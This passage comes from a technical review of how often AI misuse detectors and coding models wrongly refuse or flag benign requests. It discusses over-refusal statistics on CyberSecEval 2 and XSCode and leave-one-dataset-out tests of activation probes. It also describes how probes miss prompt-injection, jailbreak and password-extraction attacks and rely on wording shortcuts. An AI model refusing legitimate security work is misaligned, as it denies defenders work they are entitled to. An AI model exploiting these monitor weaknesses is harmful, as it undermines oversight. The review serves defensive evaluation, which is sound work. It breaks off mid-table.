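Refusal rates on the CyberSecEval 2 set are far higher than on ordinary tasks. The lowest, 3.9%, is more than five times the highest rate Wu and colleagues found for any model on SWE-Bench Pro with proactive security instructions. The studies used different models and instructions, so this ratio is only a rough guide. All six models in the table had a system prompt with general safety rules, and they might refuse less without it. With 750 prompts, sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 points for Qwen3-32B. The gap between those two models is therefore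 real, but the order of the three models between 6.0% and 7.5% could be due to chance.

Even the middle column may include answers that aren't refusals. The judge sorts each answer into one of four categories (refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate), and Liu and colleagues describe the first three as over-refusal. If they applied that rule here, a model that answered a harmless request with dangerous instructions would get the same mark as one that refused.

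XSCode's score is further from a pure refusal rate, because a model passes a prompt only if it answers and Amazon's code analyser CodeGuru finds no security flaw in the code. If a model refuses a share r of the prompts and a share v of its answers contain insecure code, its score is (1 − r)(1 − v). We can't calculate r and v from the score alone, but the score sets an upper limit on r. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 15.3% of the 589 prompts, so it refused at most about 90 and may have refused none.

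The combined score probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4 did best on one set and worst on the other. If it refused 3.9% of the XSCode prompts, the same share as on the CyberSecEval 2 set, then about 12% of its answers must have contained insecure code, accounting for three-quarters of its failures. That would fit its result on CodeLMSec, a code security test in the same paper, where 64.1% of its code was secure, compared with 94.8% for PurpCode-32B. Sampling error could also explain its last place, since the five models other than PurpCode-32B all failed between 12.4% and 15.3% of the prompts.

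PurpCode-32B's lead on XSCode is too large to be chance, but Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru as a source of reward when training it. Unlike the other five models, it was trained to write code that this analyser accepts, so XSCode is partly an in-distribution test for it. On the CyberSecEval 2 set, which doesn't involve CodeGuru, PurpCode-32B came third.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that a model can learn to write secure code without many false refusals. Liu and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model in several ways. With an older method, SafeCoder, 97.9% of the model's code on CodeLMSec was secure, but it properly answered only 26.3% of the CyberSecEval 2 set, down from 90.1% before training. With PurpCode's method, 98.4% of its code was secure and it properly answered 97.9% of the set. Liu and colleagues attribute SafeCoder's low answer rate to over-refusal.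 Some of the drop may also come from a general loss of coding ability, since the SafeCoder model's pass rate on an extended version of HumanEval fell from 79.9% to 48.8%.

### One port scanner, two policies

Every rate in the table depends on someone's decision about which requests are benign. For example, someone might ask for a Python script that tries to connect to every port on every machine in an address range and lists the open ports. Network administrators run such scans to find forgotten servers, but intruders also use them to find a way in. Bhatt and colleagues give port scanning as an example of a request that is sometimes legitimate.

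One reasonable policy forbids code only if it would enable malicious activity in most contexts. Liu and colleagues include this test in the instructions they use to generate training answers for PurpCode. If most people who ask for a port scanner are checking networks they run, the request is benign and flagging it is an error. This policy means the script will help some intruders, but they could download a free scanner anyway.

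A stricter policy forbids tools for exploring a network unless the user shows that they have permission. The attack requests in CyberSecEval are closer to this policy. One is for a script that scans a network for services with remote execution vulnerabilities, and the benchmark counts compliance as helping with an attack. The port scanner in the example accepts any address range, and the prompt does not mention who owns the machines, so the flag is correct under the stricter policy. Administrators then have to show that they have permission or write the script by hand.

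Neither policy is unreasonable, but the choice between them can change a detector's FPR severalfold. Suppose that 75 of 750 borderline prompts are requests like the port scanner. A detector flags 45 of these and 15 of the other 675. Under the first policy, all 750 prompts are benign, so all 60 flags are errors and the FPR is 8.0% (60 of 750). Under the second, the 75 prompts are malicious, so only 15 flags are errors and the FPR is 2.2% (15 of 675). The other 45 flags are then correct detections, and recall on the 75 prompts is 60%.

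*PurpCode* contains a real example of the same ambiguity. A user asks for Python code that sends an email and returns whether delivery succeeded, and tells the model not to consider security measures. The PurpCode model refuses, which is correct under its rules because they forbid insecure code even for educational purposes. Under a policy that forbids only help for attackers, refusing someone who wants a quick mail script would be a false positive.

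### Agreement between labellers

Even with a fixed policy, two people may apply it differently to the same prompt. The usual measure of their consistency is kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the labellers use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. If two people each call 95% of prompts benign at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, and kappa is still 0.

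*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. None reports a kappa or similar measure of agreement between independent annotators for its refusal labels. Some collections rely on their creators' judgement. Others take the label from the item's origin, such as a repository of known malware, or from an automated classifier.

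MalwareBench, one of the thirteen, comes closer than most to a check. It compared the verdicts of several judge models with those of human experts on 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 67%. If other collections used a single judge model of this quality without such a check, a substantial share of their labels could be wrong.

The review excludes sets that measure false refusals, including CyberSecEval 2's, but its finding still matters for false positives. A detector trained on the collections it covers learns to flag requests similar to any harmless prompt labeled malicious. If the same mislabeled prompt is in the test data, flagging it counts as a success, so the false positive doesn't show up in the results.

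Errors in the other direction inflate the FPR. If a share e of a "benign" set is really malicious, a detector with true false-positive rate f and recall r has a measured FPR of

(1 − e)f + er.

If a detector has a true FPR of 0.5% and catches 90% of attacks, its measured FPR rises to 1.4% when 1% of the set consists of attacks mislabelled as benign, and to 5.0% when 5% does. In a set the size of XSCode, 1% is about six prompts. Mislabelling raises the measured FPR more for a good detector than for a poor one because a good detector catches more of the mislabelled attacks. Borderline sets are especially prone to labelling errors because their prompts are difficult to label by design. A tester who reports an FPR below 1% on such a set needs very accurate labels, and rereading each flagged prompt is an easy way to check them.

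### A prompt bank labelled by vote

For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) took 3,133 prompts from four collections and asked five language models whether each prompt requests code or knowledge. A request for code, such as "write a keylogger", should produce something that runs, while a request for knowledge, such as "explain how a keylogger works", should produce an explanation. Each label needed at least three of the five votes. Agreement among the models, measured by kappa, was 0.876. The resulting bank contains 1,554 code prompts and 388 knowledge prompts.

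*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) expands the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight collections and uses a new panel of judges. By majority vote, the judges labelled 4,748 as code prompts and 1,923 as knowledge prompts, and they reached no majority on the other 4. At least four judges agreed on 95.0% of the prompts, and kappa was 0.767. The two panels' majority labels matched on 94.45% of the prompts that both had labelled.

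The new paper presents this match as strong evidence that the distinction is real, on the grounds that the panels share no judges. However, both papers list Qwen3-Coder-Next as a judge, and the new panel replaces GLM-5 with GLM-5.1 from the same company. The panels are therefore less independent than claimed, although the overlap probably does not explain such close agreement, since the other three judges are different. The papers also disagree on how many prompts failed to reach a majority with the first panel. The first paper reports none, while the second reports 98.

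In unpublished work that Young and Moody cite in their review, thirteen coding models refused nearly all harmful requests for knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If benign requests show a similar gap, a borderline set made up mostly of questions would give a different rate from one made up mostly of coding tasks, so a tester should report results for questions and coding tasks separately.

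The new bank also shows that kappa can mislead when nearly every item belongs in the same category. A majority of judges labeled each of the 473 prompts from one collection, RMCBench, as code. Average pairwise agreement was 0.975, but kappa was −0.012. When nearly every vote is the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, so the formula divides by a number close to 0. A benign test set should have this problem too, since ideally every item in it is benign. Researchers can get a meaningful kappa by mixing malicious prompts into the batch that annotators label, or they can report the raw agreement.

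Judge models can agree closely on wrong labels if they share the same mistakes. More importantly for a false positive rate, the five judges voted only on the kind of output, not on whether the request was harmful. The bank assumes that each prompt is harmful or benign based on the collection it came from, and this assumption fails for at least one of the eight collections.

### Innoc2Scam-bench: harmless prompts, malicious code

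Innoc2Scam-bench (2025) contains 1,559 requests that a developer might innocently make. According to Young and Moody's review, its authors started from the addresses of known scam websites and used an AI agent to write ordinary-looking programming prompts related to them. They kept the prompts for which all four of the models they used produced malicious code. Code counted as malicious if it contained a scam address, as judged by three services that track malicious addresses. In an extended test of seven models from 2025, the rate of malicious code was between 12.7% and 43.8%, depending on the model.

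A detector that reads the prompt and one that reads the output can disagree about the same exchange and both be right, as when a user asks for something harmless and the model supplies code that sends people to a scam site. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 harmless prompts and produces malicious code for 12.7% of them. An output detector that catches 90% of the malicious answers and never flags a benign one raises 114 flags. A tester who labels by the prompt counts all 114 as false positives and reports a false positive rate of 11.4%, while a tester who labels by the output reports 0%. If the model produced malicious code 43.8% of the time, the first tester would report 39.4% for the same detector.

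Whether the request should be labeled benign depends on what action the flag triggers. Blocking the answer protects the user, who would otherwise have put a scam address in their own program, but suspending their account would punish the victim. A company that uses one detector for both actions needs a separate false-positive rate for each.

The expanded bank from *Code as a Weapon* includes 1,377 of these prompts, and the vote labelled 971 of them as requests for code. Those 971 make up about a fifth of the bank's 4,748 code prompts, which the paper describes as executable malicious-code requests. If a tester used all 4,748 as the malicious half of a test, a prompt detector that let the 971 through and caught 90% of the rest would have a recall of about 72%, even though a human reader would also let through most of the apparent misses. If the developers then lowered the threshold to catch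 them, the detector would start to flag ordinary programming work.

### Whether borderline sets exaggerate the burden

Most programmers rarely send borderline requests, so refusal rates on borderline sets can greatly overstate how often a model refuses their benign requests overall. If 2% of a programmer's benign requests were borderline and a model never refused the rest, the rates on the CyberSecEval 2 set would imply overall false refusal rates between 0.08% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.45% for Qwen3-32B, which refuses 22.5% of the set. The prompts in the two sets were also not chosen in proportion to how often people send them, so even the refusal rate for borderline requests in general may be different.

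These requests are a normal part of the job for people who defend computer systems. A security engineer who sends 20 of them a day would expect about 0.8 refusals a day from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Qwen3-32B. An average over all users would not show how often these engineers are refused. Young and Moody warn in their first bank paper that refusing both code and explanations too readily could undermine security education, research and defence.

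The reply fits the CyberSecEval 2 set better than XSCode because the CyberSecEval 2 set explicitly covers cyberdefence. XSCode avoids any preference about security, and its prompts are mostly everyday tasks with unlucky wording, so a refusal there could just as well affect a web developer who has never thought about attacks. In that case the objection doesn't apply to XSCode either. Separate counts of refusals and insecure answers on XSCode would show how often a model's reaction to a keyword affects ordinary programmers, which can't be determined from the combined score.

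Both sides have a point because they estimate different quantities. A borderline set can show that one model handles difficult benign requests better than another, and Qwen3-32B's 22.5% rate gives a security team clear reason for concern. But neither set is a sample of real requests from defenders. To turn such a rate into a forecast, the team would need to know what share of its own requests are borderline and have some evidence that the test prompts resemble its work.

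The test sets may understate how often some defenders are wrongly flagged. They consist of single prompts, whereas an analyst investigating a break-in may give a coding assistant the intruder's script and ask what it does. Much of the text the detector reads is then a real attack, so the request is harder to recognize as benign than a harmless prompt with a few suspicious words.

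## Experiments that hold out whole datasets

None of the systems tested on ordinary programming tasks had both an in-distribution FPR and an external one. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can supply both without new data, because it holds out each dataset in a collection in turn and uses it as the external test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied LODO to probes that detect malicious prompts. It has no separate result for code, but a follow-up study held out three sets of benign Python tasks.

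### The procedure

A tester with K datasets trains K detectors, one per round. In round i, the tester

1. removes the whole of dataset Dᵢ from the training data,
2. trains a fresh detector on the other K − 1 datasets,
3. runs that detector on Dᵢ and records a metric such as accuracy or AUC.

In symbols,

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the detector from round i, which has never seen an item from Dᵢ. If Dᵢ is wholly benign, the accuracy at a fixed threshold is one minus the FPR.

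The usual alternative is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the datasets together, cuts the mixture into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then has items in both the training and test data, so cross-validation is an in-distribution test.

A LODO round is an external test only to the extent that the held-out dataset differs from the others. Fomin reports 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts that several benign datasets share. The detector has therefore been trained on some of the benign prompts it is tested on, which probably makes the benign results slightly too good.

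### Results on 18 datasets

Fomin's collection has 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The hidden instructions are not misuse in the narrow sense, because the user is the victim. One tiny dataset shares its format with a larger one, so Fomin merged the two for testing, which leaves 17 rounds of testing. Five of the 17 test sets are entirely benign, six are entirely malicious and six are mixed.

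The main detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the user's message. It was almost perfect in cross-validation on all four main models but clearly worse under LODO.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the LODO figures, Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and computed one AUC, so a malicious prompt scored by one probe is ranked against benign prompts scored by others. If one round's probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own test set correctly. This could explain some of the gap, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On the six datasets with official test splits, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points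 lower when its training data excluded the dataset being tested.

One of the six datasets, a set of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, is wholly benign, so every error on it is a false positive. This allows a comparison of FPRs inside and outside the training distribution, which the coding tests did not. With other Enron emails in the training data, the probe was right on 99.2% of 4,000 test emails, an FPR of 0.8%. When Fomin held out the dataset, accuracy on 10,000 Enron emails was 82.6%, an FPR of 17.4%. The two test samples differ, but that hardly explains an FPR about 22 times as high.

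The other wholly benign datasets had much lower false positive rates. The table also includes a partial repeat on a larger model, using activations from one of its middle layers.

| Held-out benign dataset | Content | FPR, Llama-3.1-8B | FPR, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | everyday instructions | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| OpenOrca | instructions and reasoning tasks | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| SoftAge | prompts from a prompt-writing dataset | 4.9% | 3.0% |
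| 10k_prompts | varied user prompts | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| Enron | business emails | 17.4% | 19.5% |

Across all five datasets, the smaller model's FPR was 6.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.7% at 0.9. Enron accounts for about a quarter of the benign samples but more than 60% of the false positives at the lower threshold, so the overall FPR depends mostly on how many emails are in the collection.

None of the five is a code dataset. SoftAge contains at least some programming questions, such as a request for help with a React web application, but Fomin does not separate them. BIPIA, one of the mixed datasets, has attacks embedded in emails, tables and code. About 95% of its 15,000 samples are malicious, so about 700 are benign across the three formats. The probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%, but the results don't show how often it flagged the benign code.

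A detector with no training data of its own can also have a high FPR on emails. Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge with several wordings of the instruction, and its FPR ranged from 0.5% to 18.9% depending on the wording. With the worst wording, which gave the model the role of a security analyst, the judge caught 93% of the hidden instructions but flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca and 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA. Email may be a hard format for a detector that flags inputs readily, whatever its training data.

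### What a fall in AUC leaves open

AUC compares malicious items with benign ones, so it can't be computed for a dataset with only benign items. Only six of Fomin's 17 rounds can have their own AUC. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested 29 datasets in the same way in *Latent Undertow*, and seven of those can have one. For the other rounds, a tester needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

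A fall in AUC also doesn't show whether the detector flags more harmless items or misses more attacks. In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 6.8% of the benign samples but missed 21% to 33% of the harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and password extractions. The probes in *False Sense of Security* also failed mainly by missing attacks. After training on Alpaca and one malicious dataset, they flagged 5% to 21% of prompts from Dolly, which they had not seen. They caught at most 43% of the attacks in two unseen malicious datasets, and a few caught almost none.

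*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the reverse with the instruction files known as agent skills. It tested classifiers trained on labelled skills, including one that uses only word frequencies. That classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes, fell from 0.932 on a random split to 0.665 with whole sources held out. Nearly all of the drop came from false positives. With sources held out, the classifier missed 37 of 839 malicious skills (4.4%) but flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62.4%).

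One source produced 293 of those 340 false positives. It must contain at least 293 of the 545 benign skills, so at most 252 came from other sources. Those skills produced the remaining 47 false positives, an FPR of at least 19%. An overall score would not show that most false positives came from one source, or what the FPR was on the others, so using LODO to learn about false positives requires looking at each benign dataset separately.

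### How a detector learns the dataset

When every item from a source has the same label, a classifier can label those items correctly just by recognising the source, and the presence of code can reveal the source.

In a hypothetical example, a training set contains 1,000 malicious prompts, all with code in them, such as a half-written keylogger to complete, and 1,000 benign prompts, all in prose, such as requests for recipes. The simplest rule that separates the two is to flag anything that contains code. This rule has an FPR of 0% and a recall of 100% on held-back items from the same sources, but an FPR of 100% on the 164 HumanEval tasks.

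Suppose instead that the malicious prompts were all prose and the benign prompts were all programming exercises. The simplest rule would then be to pass anything that contains code. The in-distribution result would again be perfect, and the FPR on HumanEval would be 0%, but the detector would also pass the keylogger and flag the recipes. The two detectors would have the worst and best possible FPRs on the same benign code, though neither would have learned anything about attacks.

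LODO exposes a detector that has learned the rule "code is malicious" if the collection has at least one benign code dataset to hold out. The opposite rule, "code is harmless", is harder to catch. If a collection has several benign code datasets and no malicious code, the detector can learn this rule from the datasets that remain in training each time the tester holds one out, so the FPR is low in every round.

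The Enron result may be a milder case of the first illustration. When Fomin held out Enron, most of the emails left in the training data were attacks. About 10,000 came from a competition in which people hid instructions in emails, and others came from BIPIA. A probe trained on that mixture could learn to associate the look of an email with attacks. Fomin did not test this explanation directly.

The information needed for such shortcuts is certainly available to a probe. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. To see which parts of a detector depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, each ideally standing for one concept. The detector gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ, which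 is positive if the feature counts towards a malicious verdict. Fomin then retrained the detector without each dataset in turn and computed the feature's retention:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ),

where wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the coefficient after training without dataset Dᵢ. Suppose that a feature for "contains code" has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full detector. Removing most datasets leaves it near 1.9, but removing the only dataset of malicious code cuts it to 0.1. Its retention is then 0.1 ÷ 2.0, or 0.05. A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing has a retention near 1, and a negative value means that the feature changed sides.

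Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 lowers the share to 14%, and a cut-off of 0.7 raises it to 56%. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts hardly separated malicious prompts from benign ones. The other six did separate them, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack to anyone who checked only how often they occurred in each class. One of those six kept just 3% of its weight when a single dataset was held out.

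Low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is spurious. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, the only large dataset of attempts to extract a password. The retention measure can't distinguish a feature that correctly recognises password extraction from one that merely recognises the passage about a secret password repeated in every Mosscap prompt, because both would lose their weight when Mosscap is missing.

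These results also don't prove that shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss, and Fomin explicitly does not claim that shortcuts are the cause. The gap also appears on mixed datasets, where the source doesn't determine the label. The average loss was 12.5 points on five of them, excluding BIPIA because it is nearly all malicious. On these datasets, the probe must have relied on finer regularities within each dataset or on how the dataset's creators distinguished malicious from benign. If it relied on the creators' distinctions, part of the gap would reflect disagreement between labellers.

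Detectors that read program files can also pick up irrelevant cues. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) examined two deep-learning malware detectors on a small dataset and found that they relied on the empty space a compiler leaves in a file and gave less weight to the compiled code.

### Held-out Python tasks and tool calls

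David and colleagues extended the collection to 29 datasets and 168,440 samples, including three sets of benign Python tasks and two sets of benign tool use, in which a model calls external functions. They tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, each at a threshold of 0.5. The linear probe uses only the last token of the user's message, and another probe averages the last 16 tokens. The other three use the whole message and combine its tokens by averaging, by learned weights (attention) or by taking the highest values (MultiMax). The table gives the FPRs on some of the held-out benign datasets, calculated from their reported accuracies.

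| Held-out benign dataset | Last token | Last 16 tokens | Average of all | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Exercise | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Python Code Alpaca | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Python Codes 25k | 1.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenOrca | 39.1% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Enron | 25.5% | 27.3% | 13.5% | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| xLAM (tool use) | 92.7% | 77.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
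| APIGen-MT (tool use) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

The rates on Python are among the lowest in the experiment, and with 5,000 or 10,000 prompts per set, chance has little effect on them. However, the paper lists the same repository as the source of both Code Exercise and Python Code Alpaca. Unless that is an error, holding out one of them leaves data from the same source in training, so their near-zero rates are effectively in-distribution results. The rate on Python Codes 25k, 1.8% to 3.5%, is the better estimate for unfamiliar Python.

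Even that estimate is for a detector trained on plenty of benign Python, because the other two Python sets stayed in the training data. Hardly any of the malicious datasets contain code, so this is close to the reversed illustration, in which a detector learns that code is harmless. David and colleagues would have had to hold out all three Python sets together to find out how a probe trained on no benign code treats it. In a comparable earlier test on benign data in general, Fomin held out all five wholly benign datasets at once instead of one at a time, and the FPR on them rose by 3.7 percentage points.

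The tool-use results suggest what can happen when most of the similar training data is malicious instead of benign. Two datasets of attacks on tool-using agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, contribute about 6,000 samples, nearly all malicious. With APIGen-MT held out, the only benign tool-use data left is xLAM, and every probe flagged almost everything in APIGen-MT. On xLAM, the attention and MultiMax probes flagged less than 1%, while the other three designs flagged more than three-quarters. David and colleagues attribute the worst cases to scores that drift on unfamiliar data. Because coding assistants call tools constantly, these false positives matter more for them than the reassuring result on Python exercises.

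A LODO rate also depends on the other datasets in the collection, not just on the detector and the held-out dataset. Both studies tested a linear probe on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B with OpenOrca held out. The FPR was 2.0% in Fomin's study and 39.1% in the later one, although the later one trained on more benign datasets. The details of training also differed, so the additional data may not explain the increase. Still, either result alone would give a reader a badly wrong idea of how often such a probe flags OpenOrca examples.

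### Harmless requests in the wording of attacks

A held-out dataset can differ from the training data in topic, format, length and style all at once, which makes it hard to tell what the detector was reacting to. *False Sense of Security* changed one thing at a time. Its probes reached at least 98% accuracy on held-back items, but in many cases so did naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short phrases, and most of the naive Bayes scores were above 95%. High accuracy on this test is therefore poor evidence that a probe recognizes harm.

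The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector that had learned to recognize harm would classify these prompts as benign, but the probes had an FPR of 63% to 92% on them, depending on the model and the datasets.

GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent prompts so that they no longer followed the typical wording of the attack datasets. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The meaning had stayed the same, so the difference must come from the wording. Trigger words also had an effect. The FPR was between 40% and 80% on the harmless half of XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Killing a process just means stopping a program, and programmers routinely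 ask how to do it.

The rewritten prompts are an extremely hard test because each one is a near copy of a prompt from the malicious dataset the probe was trained on, with a word or two changed. Some also read oddly because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, so "launder money" became "lauder clothes". The FPR of 63% to 92% is therefore not a good estimate of the rate on real requests, but the comparison does show that the probes relied heavily on phrasing.

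The underlying language models can distinguish benign from malicious prompts when instructed to classify them. Three of them were right on at least 99.8% of the benign items from Alpaca and Dolly and at least 96.5% of the malicious items from two attack datasets. A probe reads the activations of the same models, so those activations probably contain the information it needs, but training on a few datasets doesn't teach the probe to use it. The four datasets are old and public, though, so the models may have been trained on them.

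### Typos

A probe can also react to changes in the text that don't affect its meaning. For the main experiment in *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues added about three small errors to each prompt, such as a letter in the last word replaced by one from a neighbouring key, a stray capital or a missing full stop. The language model could still interpret most of the prompts. For example, when asked for the capital of "Crance", it treated the word as a misspelling of France and answered Paris.

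At an FPR of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4% for the probe that reads only the last token, but by half a percentage point or less for probes that read the whole message. A typo rotates the model's activation at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The last-token probe is therefore most affected by typos near the end of a message. With a typo in every second word, however, the probe that averages all tokens lost 16.8 points of recall, more than twice as much as the last-token probe.

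The experiment gives limited information about false positives because David and colleagues readjusted the threshold to bring the FPR on the misspelled prompts back to 1%, so the whole loss appears as missed attacks. They do not report the FPR at the old threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misspellings raised the average benign score by 0.021. One benign prompt in twenty gained at least 0.185, enough to push a borderline prompt over the threshold. The shift among malicious prompts was larger, with one in twenty losing at least 0.49. Recall fell by 12 points but AUC fell by only 0.55, so AUC alone would have been a poor indicator of the loss.

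A new dataset lowers the last-token probe's performance far more than typos do. On the seven mixed datasets in the LODO test, its average recall at a 1% FPR was 38.9% without any added typos, even with a new threshold set for each dataset.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier work on datasets it hasn't seen. One trains the detector against a second classifier that tries to guess the dataset, so that the detector learns to discard information that identifies it. Others give small datasets more weight, balance the types of attack, or balance the malicious and benign classes. None helped much. Overall LODO accuracy changed by between -1.75 and +0.7 points, and the 0.7-point gain came from deleting the shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B. Fomin tuned the methods reasonably but not exhaustively, and doesn't report false positives separately.

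The method with the worst result was Fomin's removal of the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 for removing 16 random directions. Recall rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on one set of tool attacks. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack, so a developer can't simply remove it.

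Changing where the probe reads worked better than changing its training data. David and colleagues append a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of it, and discard the text before the model writes its answer. The effect of a typo has faded by that point, and recall on the misspelled prompts rose to 98.7%. The added text also raised average recall on unfamiliar datasets from 38.9% to 47.2% at an FPR of 1%.

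David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, then examined what the added text should say. They compared several versions under LODO, on 13 datasets and three models. To fill in the missing AUCs, they ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. That gives every attack dataset an AUC, but it can't show which benign dataset the false positives come from.

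Telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, which was already near the ceiling. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" did about as well, while an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference on Llama. So for ranking prompts, the request to classify mattered far more than the categories it named. The categories did matter at a strict threshold of 1% FPR, where naming the real ones raised Llama's average recall from about 31% to about 51%, while "A" and "B" lowered it to about 23%.

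The best version still missed almost half of the attacks on Llama. An operator could instead use the improvement to reduce false positives, by raising the threshold until recall fell to its old level, but David and Fomin do not report how low the FPR would go. They also tested only chat-style prompts, and they call the method's extension to code or transcripts of tool calls "a conjecture, not a result".

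If a detector flags benign items because they look unlike the benign items in its training data, training it on more varied ones should help. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, balancing the data cut the word-based classifier's FPR on unseen sources from 62.4% to 43.3%, which is still too high for practical use.

The security company Sophos (2025) searched specifically for unusual benign data. Its classifier classifies command lines, the typed instructions that start programs and administer computers. Developers usually take benign examples from common, simple commands because those are easy to label in bulk. A classifier trained on them can learn to treat any long or complicated command as an attack, a shortcut similar to treating every email as an attack.

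Sophos ran anomaly detection, a search for items that deviate from the usual pattern, on about 50 million different command lines a day throughout January 2025. It removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's model o3-mini label the rest as malicious or benign. Human analysts checked a week of this data and found the benign labels almost always correct. The researchers had hoped to find attacks, but the unusual but harmless command lines proved more useful, and they added these to the training data.

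They tested the classifiers on commands from the three weeks after the training period and on an expert-labelled set drawn largely from investigations of real incidents.

| Training data | AUC, following three weeks | AUC, expert-labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Mixed sources + unusual benign commands | 0.999 | 0.894 |
| Simple pattern rules | 0.999 | 0.707 |
| Simple pattern rules + unusual benign commands | 0.999 | 0.769 |

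On the later commands, which resemble the training data, all four classifiers look perfect. On the expert-labelled set, the classifier trained on mixed sources was not much better than guessing until Sophos added the unusual benign commands. Because Sophos added only benign commands, the improvement most likely comes from lower scores on harmless but complicated commands, which fits its claim of significantly fewer false positives.

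But this is a vendor's account of its own method, and it gives no FPR. The size of the benefit also varied a lot. With a scaled-down version of the search, which sampled 4 million commands a day, the classifier trained on pattern rules barely improved on the expert-labelled set (from 0.707 to 0.708). Sophos' *Three headed dogs and long tails*, which announces follow-up research on unusual files, still describes such files as a source of false positives, because the benign files in training sets are mostly simple and common.

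## Google DeepMind's tests of cyber-misuse detectors for Gemini

A company with a deployed model can test its detectors on the distribution shifts it expects from its own users, instead of assembling shifts from public datasets. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the fullest test of this kind. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. False positives are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

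### Four kinds of benign input

The first benign set contains short prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues call flags on such prompts "overtriggering". The training prompts include coding and chat traffic from one Google service, and the validation and test prompts include traffic from another. The researchers chose the threshold for flagging using validation prompts that exclude coding, then tested it only on coding prompts. This shows whether a threshold chosen on other benign traffic also works on coding prompts.

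The second set contains short borderline prompts, such as requests to explain how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 or to review code for vulnerabilities. Security experts chose and labelled these prompts. The third set contains synthetic conversations that discuss security over several turns. They imitate attacks in which the user reveals a harmful aim only gradually, but they never become malicious.

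The prompts in the fourth set average more than 900,000 tokens. To make each one, the researchers took a real coding query, had Gemini recall related public repositories, and put the code from the permissively licensed ones before or after the query.

| Benign set | Used for training | Used to set the threshold | Used for testing | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
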